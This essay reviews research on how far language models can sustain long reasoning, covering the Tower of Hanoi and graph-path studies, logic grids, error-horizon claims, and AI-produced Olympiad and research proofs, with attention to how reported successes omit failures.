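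One objection is that some answers were too long for a model to write out. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the 1,023 moves for 10 disks take about 10,000 tokens, and the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take about 328,000. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model could write out the solution for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000), however well it reasoned.

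This can't explain failures at 8 or 9 disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen accepts this but argues that models chose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. *Lost in Context* (2026) has since used the Tower of Hanoi to study how models behave under such pressure, which it calls "context anxiety".

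Some models may well have cut their answers short, but Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move. With 8 disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and cutting an answer short doesn't explain a wrong move that early. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports a breakdown at roughly 7 to 8 disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, in tests where no output was cut off.

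Lawsen's other objection was clearly right. The researchers had given models River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that a boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs across if k is 2 or 3, and any number of pairs if k is at least 4. It reports that models tested only on solvable puzzles easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

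That result doesn't contradict the failures at three pairs, because those puzzles had a boat for two. Three pairs is the most that a boat for two can get across under the rule, so there is very little room for error. With a boat for four, the solver can repeat a simple pattern as often as necessary. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

In a revised version of the paper, the Apple researchers dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They describe the larger crossings as less suitable for testing planning, but those puzzles had no solution. The version published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still reports a "complete accuracy collapse". The collapse at 8 or 9 disks remains after the corrections, so the main conclusion has to be judged on those smaller puzzles.

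### Executing a known algorithm

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure their accuracy reliably. The models evidently knew the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

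Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in 2025 that the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi matter because the algorithm for solving it is well known. People also make mistakes on long Hanoi puzzles, but computers are supposed to be more reliable, and AI programs solved the puzzle in the 1950s. He pointed out that the 255 moves needed for 8 disks fit easily within the models' output limits.

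I think Marcus is right that this is a real failure of execution. Someone who relies on a model to carry out a long procedure by hand needs to know that it may go wrong after 50 moves. But the failure is weak evidence about whether the model can reason its way to a solution, since it already knows one. The number of moves also overstates the reasoning depth required, because one can find any Hanoi move without working through the earlier ones. In the shortest solution, you can work out which disk to move by writing the move's number in binary and counting the zeros at the end. Move 96 is 1100000 in binary, which ends in five zeros, so it moves the sixth-smallest disk.

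The Apple team also gave models an algorithm in the prompt, and the collapse still came at about the same point. They concluded that models struggle even to follow prescribed steps, which is a reasonable interpretation of the Tower of Hanoi result. They repeated the test with Checker Jumping to show that the result wasn't specific to a famous puzzle, but this evidence is weak because the algorithm they supplied is a general search procedure that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, and carrying it out by hand could take far more than the solution's 24 moves.

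Language models can execute the Hanoi algorithm for much longer inside a system that catches mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one called MAKER, which splits the task into tiny steps and has several model calls vote on each one. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that the individual steps are easy and that their errors can be corrected, but not that a model could do the same in one long answer, because people designed the splitting and voting.

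### Paths through graphs

Rameshkumar and colleagues wanted a task that is easy to scale but whose answers don't grow exponentially. They gave models a list of one-way links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. On the hardest category of NLGraph, an older test of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o. But its graphs are so densely linked that a model rarely has to look more than two links ahead.

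The new dataset measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of searching needed to tell which first step leads to the goal. The example about Fae has a lookahead of 2 because the model has to follow both options one step further to see that only "imuack" leads to "detmi". Rameshkumar and colleagues used lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2 to 16 options at the start and 10 graphs for each combination.

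Every model's accuracy fell abruptly towards zero as lookahead grew, though the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini remained accurate at greater lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o. The reasoning models' accuracy fell at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more options. The full o3 model, tested at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two options and zero with more.

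When the same graphs appeared as facts about invented categories, the models only had to name the next step of the proof, but R1 and o3-mini still began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy settled near one half with two options and near one quarter with four, which is consistent with guessing. Saparov and He's finding therefore still applies to these reasoning models, but at much greater depth.

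The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so those limits weren't the cause. The models also wrote less as the graphs grew, which the Apple team had seen too. The researchers concluded that the constraint was reasoning ability.

Their other results suggest a narrower explanation, that models have trouble finding the right link in a long, jumbled list. The prompt gives the links in shuffled order, and the list gets longer as lookahead grows. In 20 failures where R1 reported that no path existed, it had overlooked a link at an intermediate step in 15 and one of the options at the start in 5. Models also failed on long chains with no choices at all, where they only had to keep finding the next link. When the prompt listed those links in order, all models were nearly perfect. An ordered list lets a model copy the answer, so this result doesn't show that models can reason deeply,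 but it does show that searching the jumbled list causes much of the difficulty. A model that overlooks one line in a hundred will fail on a deep graph even if its search method is perfect.

Rameshkumar and colleagues then measured how deep real problems are. A lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile both in a large graph of Wikidata facts and in a combined set of 24 other graphs. Questions of the kind they tested would therefore almost always fall within the reasoning models' range. One exception, a question about asteroids, would take 177 steps.

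Their claim that most real cases are within range is weaker for mathematical proofs. They treat the number of lines in a proof as its lookahead. In their collection, the median proof has 16 lines and a quarter have more than 32, while the models' accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of around 16 to 32. Line count probably isn't a fair measure of how far ahead one has to search, since many lines of a proof follow directly from the one before. If it were, many ordinary proofs would be out of reach for these models.

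### Logic grids

Bill Yuchen Lin, who co-wrote *Faith and Fate*, later led a larger study of logic grid puzzles. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 puzzles, with up to six houses and six attributes. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with puzzle size, from 24⁴ (about 330,000) for four houses with four attributes to 720⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷) for six houses with six.

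OpenAI's o1 solved about four fifths of the puzzles, compared with about a third for GPT-4o. Accuracy still fell as the puzzles grew, a decline Lin and colleagues call the "curse of complexity". Larger models and more computation per answer didn't remove it.

Some decline is unsurprising because large logic grids can be hard for any program. The number of arrangements also overstates the difficulty, since one good clue can rule out most of them. The result fits the usual pattern, in which reasoning models can solve a wider range of puzzles but still do worse as the puzzles get larger.

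### A horizon at 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* makes the strongest claim of these studies, that the collapse comes from the transformer's architecture. Its main task is to put up to 16 numbered items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the new order after each swap. For example, it takes three swaps to sort 3, 1, 4, 2, 5:

3, 1, 4, 2, 5 → 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 → 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 → 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

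The researchers measured depth by the smallest number of swaps needed, though any sequence that worked counted as correct. GPT-4o solved 78% of problems at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. The 50% horizon was between 19 and 31 swaps for all twelve models they tested. These are eight of them:

| Model | 50% horizon | Accuracy beyond 20 swaps | With a solver program |
|---|---|---|---|
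| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 | 17.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 18.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 34.8% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28 | 27.8% | 87.9% |
| o3 | 29 | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 39.7% | 93.1% |
| o3-mini | 31 | 42.1% | 94.2% |

The paper's explanation is that attention spreads more thinly as the text grows, so each step is slightly more likely to go wrong than the one before. If the error rate at step i is ε₀ + γ′i, the probability of d flawless steps is at most about

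exp(−ε₀d − γ′d²/2).

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated ε₀ at 2% and γ′ at 0.1 percentage points per step. With these values, the formula gives 35% at depth 30, close to the measured 34%. This agreement does not test the theory, because the researchers chose the values to fit the same data.

Two other results are meant to show that the ceiling is architectural. Telling models to reason longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy beyond depth 20 from 18.4% to 19.3%.

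Neither result supports such a broad conclusion. One small model trained to imitate 5,000 examples can't show what a larger one could learn, as the paper acknowledges. The small model's training was also very different from the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The paper's slides state that long reasoning causes the failure, but none of the five experimental conditions asked models to answer without written steps, so there is no baseline for comparison.

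The models could also have been allowed more reasoning. o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, so the paper calls the reasoning models' horizons lower bounds. Visible output was capped at 8,192 tokens, although in a sample of 2,880 failed responses, only 12 were cut short by the cap or a lost connection. The researchers also set the models to always choose the most likely token, which made R1 fail sooner in Apple's tests.

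The paper's theory doesn't predict a horizon near 30 either. Its bound on how much information one attention layer can retrieve is about 18,400 bits for a model of GPT-3's dimensions, while specifying the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits. The researchers accept that total capacity isn't the constraint. They suggest that the amount usable at each step shrinks, but call the link between this idea and their theorem an open problem. The spread of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the rise in error rate that their formula requires.

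The horizons also do not closely follow the design of the networks. The paper fits them to the square root of a network's width, using four models. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, the fitted formula would give a horizon of about 9 steps, but a 2026 thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports about 19.5 on other tasks. In the table above, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy beyond 20 swaps, yet their horizons are 28 and 22, which is hard to explain if their accuracy declines in a similar way.

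The clearest counterexample comes from He and colleagues, whose four-layer transformers tracked a puzzle with 60 possible states through 128 written steps. Transformers can therefore track states for far longer than 31 steps if they have learned to do it. The models tested in *The Deterministic Horizon* had horizons of 21 to 29 even on a task with only 4 to 16 states. *The Deterministic Horizon* is useful evidence that general-purpose models in 2025 were unreliable at tracking states without tools, and its advice to give such tasks to a program is sound, but its claim about architecture doesn't follow.

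### When written proofs lower accuracy

A study from Harvard's Kempner Institute provides better evidence that writing out the steps can do harm, because it compares models that do so with models that don't. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) created over 23 million logic statements with proofs that a computer can check. They trained some models to write a proof and then judge whether a statement was true, and others to give the verdict immediately. Training used the shorter half of the proofs, and testing used longer ones.

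Models that wrote proofs usually did better on broad, shallow sets of statements ("boules"), which had great variety and fairly short proofs, while direct answers did better on narrow, deep sets ("baguettes"). The largest gap was about 50 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on statements about whether pigeons fit into a limited number of holes. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary published in November, describes this as contrary to common intuition.

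The long proofs often failed because the model never finished them. When it reached a verdict, it made fewer ordinary mistakes than the model that answered directly. Tong and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer on a simpler task, deciding whether one symbol comes before another in a chain. When the chains doubled in length, a model that answered directly had to be twice as wide, but one that listed the whole chain first had to be four times as wide, because the one symbol that mattered was harder to pick out of a longer list.

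This need not contradict the theory that deep problems need written steps, because the study measures depth by the length of the proofs that a fixed search procedure produces, including its dead ends. Such proofs can be exponentially long for the pigeon problems, even though a standard matching algorithm can quickly decide whether every pigeon gets a permitted hole. A model that answers directly needs only a good shortcut to the verdict, and one may well exist for a narrow set of statements.

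Tong and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that imitate fixed proofs. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning can choose their own route and learn when to stop. Tong and colleagues' result is closest to Dziri and colleagues' scratchpad experiments with GPT-3.

### Location or wall?

A sharp drop on a graph looks like a wall, but the choice of horizontal axis can create one. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one. If a model makes errors at a constant rate, its success rate is therefore roughly squared with every disk. A model that solves 95% of 5-disk puzzles would score as follows:

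| Disks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 18% | 3% | 0.1% |

The model seems to collapse between 8 and 11 disks, though its error rate stays at 0.17% per move. Also, a model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 11%, so a score of zero in Apple's charts may not mean a complete lack of ability.

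A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's data, however. Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. With 8 disks, its first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. At that error rate, it would have failed about half of the 5-disk puzzles. The larger puzzle therefore made even the early moves less reliable. In one case, Claude made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

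The number of moves also does not predict which puzzles are hard. Models could make about 100 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing is rarer in the training data. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which analyses the same four puzzles, argues that the ceiling depends on the length of the solution, the number of available moves and how local their effects are.

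If a collapse point marked a limit of the architecture, it should stay in about the same place when researchers change a model's settings. In Apple's Blocks World tests, it moved a lot, even though the network and its token limit stayed the same. R1 failed with 4 blocks when it always chose its most likely token. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it solved 44% of the 4-block puzzles and didn't collapse until 30 blocks.

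Newer models have solved larger puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks, the largest of which had hundreds of blocks. The comparison with Apple's version is imperfect because Apple allowed only three stacks, so a model couldn't spread all the blocks out on the table first. A fair test of how far the ceiling has moved would give the best models of late 2026 Apple's solvable puzzles and enough tokens to write every move. It would also run each model at several reasoning budgets.

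## Competition mathematics and research proofs

One false step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so long proofs are a demanding test of sustained reasoning. They are harder to control as experiments than puzzles, because researchers can't make a proof exactly one step longer while keeping everything else the same. But a model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem. Language models reached the level of the best school students in 2025, and then began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve.

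### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets school students six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the problems, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computing took two to three days.

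A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). It read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. IMO graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

OpenAI did not officially enter, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), but its experimental model solved the same five problems. OpenAI said its model followed the contestants' rules and had no tools or internet access, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Gemini had neither, according to Willison's note on Google's announcement. Three former medallists graded the OpenAI model's proofs. Scientific American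 reports that only 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

Neither result shows that a model can write five correct proofs on the first attempt. Gemini explored several solutions in parallel and combined them, and Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that models often produce many solutions and submit the one they judge best, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only their best paper. The IMO confirmed that Gemini's answers were correct, but its president said it could not validate the methods or the amount of computing used. *MathArena* (2025) found that publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same problems.

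In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced the first perfect scores by AI models at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished, worked under a time limit, and sent their models' solutions to the IMO for grading. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks. An investor who gave the problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, said all four scored a perfect 42.

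### Open problems

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture open since 1946. Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and a mathematician at Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction uses advanced tools from algebraic number theory that specialists in this kind of geometry had not expected to need.

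OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner with no added system for searching through proof strategies. Of the well-documented research results, this is probably the closest to a test of what a model can do by itself.

The best-documented proof of the autumn used a very different method, a system of AI agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages with each other. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the system solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid that starts at rest to unlimited speeds in a finite time.

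OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium Prize problems and showed them that solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean.

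Other formal proofs followed quickly. A model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, an internal Anthropic model proved VP ≠ VNP, wrote a 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026), *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

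When Lean accepts a proof, people still need to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. The theorem's statement in Lean takes nine lines, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

### What a correct proof can refute

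These results refute the forecast that transformer-based systems could not sustain a long, new and exact argument. One correct proof is enough to refute it, however many attempts failed. The companies keep their internal models' designs secret, so outsiders are assuming that these models are still transformers that generate one token at a time.

There is some truth in the objection that the models only recombine methods from their training data. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and specialists already knew the number theory behind the unit-distance result well. Scientific American reports that models in a June 2026 test often left out citations, which can make their sources hard to trace. But human mathematicians also build most proofs from existing methods, and a correct new combination is evidence against the view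 of Dziri and colleagues, who had doubted that models could combine familiar steps correctly in unfamiliar problems.

Some of the proofs took a route that experts had not expected. One October result concerns how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to raise the known minimum from four to five. OpenAI's model raised it to six by proving that any five-colouring would imply the existence of a better-behaved kind, and then that no colouring of that kind exists. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) recalls at first assuming that the model had searched for a larger network.

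The evidence is much weaker on how reliably one model can write one long chain of thought. In the Navier–Stokes work, thousands of agents shared the labour, and people decided which problems to pursue and which ideas to pass on. A mistake by one agent mattered only if the others built on it. The result shows what the whole system could do, but it does not measure a single model's error rate per step.

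### Failures that go uncounted

Companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom list the ones they don't, so rare successes can look routine when there are many attempts. A method that works once in a thousand attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 4,000.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" and put the total cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. That is a very low price, but "selection" leaves open how many other problems the model had tried. In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI reported using about 300 billion tokens across all the problems it attempted, and more than half of those tokens were spent on other problems.

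OpenAI's October release is more informative because it included statistics on attempted problems. Leech and colleagues report that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

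A success rate of 6% is extraordinary for major open problems, and most failures probably reflect the difficulty of the problems more than reasoning depth. But the rate shows why a list of solved problems, which omits the failures, can't measure reliability. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that "the average result" took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. As worded, this average also leaves out the roughly 3,600 problems without a result.

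Tests that fix the problems in advance avoid this selection. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in the second round of First Proof, a test of unseen research problems. That score dates from June 2026, before the models behind the autumn's results existed, so it no longer reflects the best systems.

### Why a long proof need not be deep

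A long proof can be wide instead of deep. A proof that splits into 1,000 separate cases of 20 lines each is 20,000 lines long, but no chain of reasoning in it is much longer than 20 lines. 1,000 people could check the cases at the same time.

Formal proofs are also long because they spell out details that mathematicians leave to the reader. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents translated a 1990s proof of the theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, using about six billion tokens. SiliconANGLE reports that the result is 13 million lines long. The agents closely followed the human proof and organised the work as a graph of smaller theorems that depended on one another. So the length is evidence that the agents can work very accurately on a large scale, but not that they can follow a chain of reasoning 13 million steps deep.

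OpenAI's Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP has about 440,000 lines, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is six times as many as Anthropic's proof of the same theorem. Yet Aaronson found the techniques in the two papers similar on first reading, so one argument is probably not six times as deep as the other.

The difficult part of a proof can also be short. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of OpenAI's August papers covers the standard set-up at length and then introduces the crucial idea in its fourth section without emphasis.

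Token counts overstate depth even more. The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. They worked in parallel, so if they wrote at similar speeds, no chain of dependent tokens could have been much longer than 13 million. The chain of reasoning in the finished proof must be far shorter, since most of what the agents wrote was exploration.

### Why proofs can succeed where puzzles fail

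Models can write research proofs, but those Apple tested on the Tower of Hanoi made mistakes after about 50 moves. This is partly because the models Apple tested were from early 2025, more than a year older than those used for the autumn's proofs. Errors also have very different consequences in the two tasks.

Mathematicians divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that they can prove separately. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas, and a model has a 90% chance of proving each one correctly, independently of the others. If it writes the whole proof without checking, its chance of getting everything right falls exponentially with the number of lemmas, to about 1 in 38,000 for all 100. If it can recognise a faulty lemma and try again, it needs about 111 attempts at single lemmas on average, 11 more than if it made no mistakes.

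Later steps in a proof use only what a lemma states, not how the model proved it, so an author can replace a faulty proof of a lemma without changing the rest of the paper. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, every move depends on the exact position of the disks, so one wrong move can make all the later ones useless.

A proof can also take many routes. For example, a proof of VP ≠ VNP can use any lower bound on circuit size that outgrows every polynomial in the matrix size n. A polynomial grows like exp(c log n) for some constant c, so a lower bound of the form exp(c (log n)^a) is enough for any a above 1. Anthropic's proof has a = 4/3 and OpenAI's has a = 5/4. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, has only one correct move at each step.

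Models can check their reasoning without a mechanical verifier. OpenAI's Olympiad model had no tools, so it had to find its own mistakes. In the Navier–Stokes and local smoothing work, OpenAI says the Lean proof came after the discovery, so Lean confirmed the finished arguments but may have played little part in finding them. The agents must have rejected many bad ideas by reading and criticising one another's work, which fits the evidence that trained reasoning models can recover from errors.

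Checking also helps with the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's tests gave models no feedback while they worked on the puzzle, whereas MAKER, which votes on every step, solved a much longer version.
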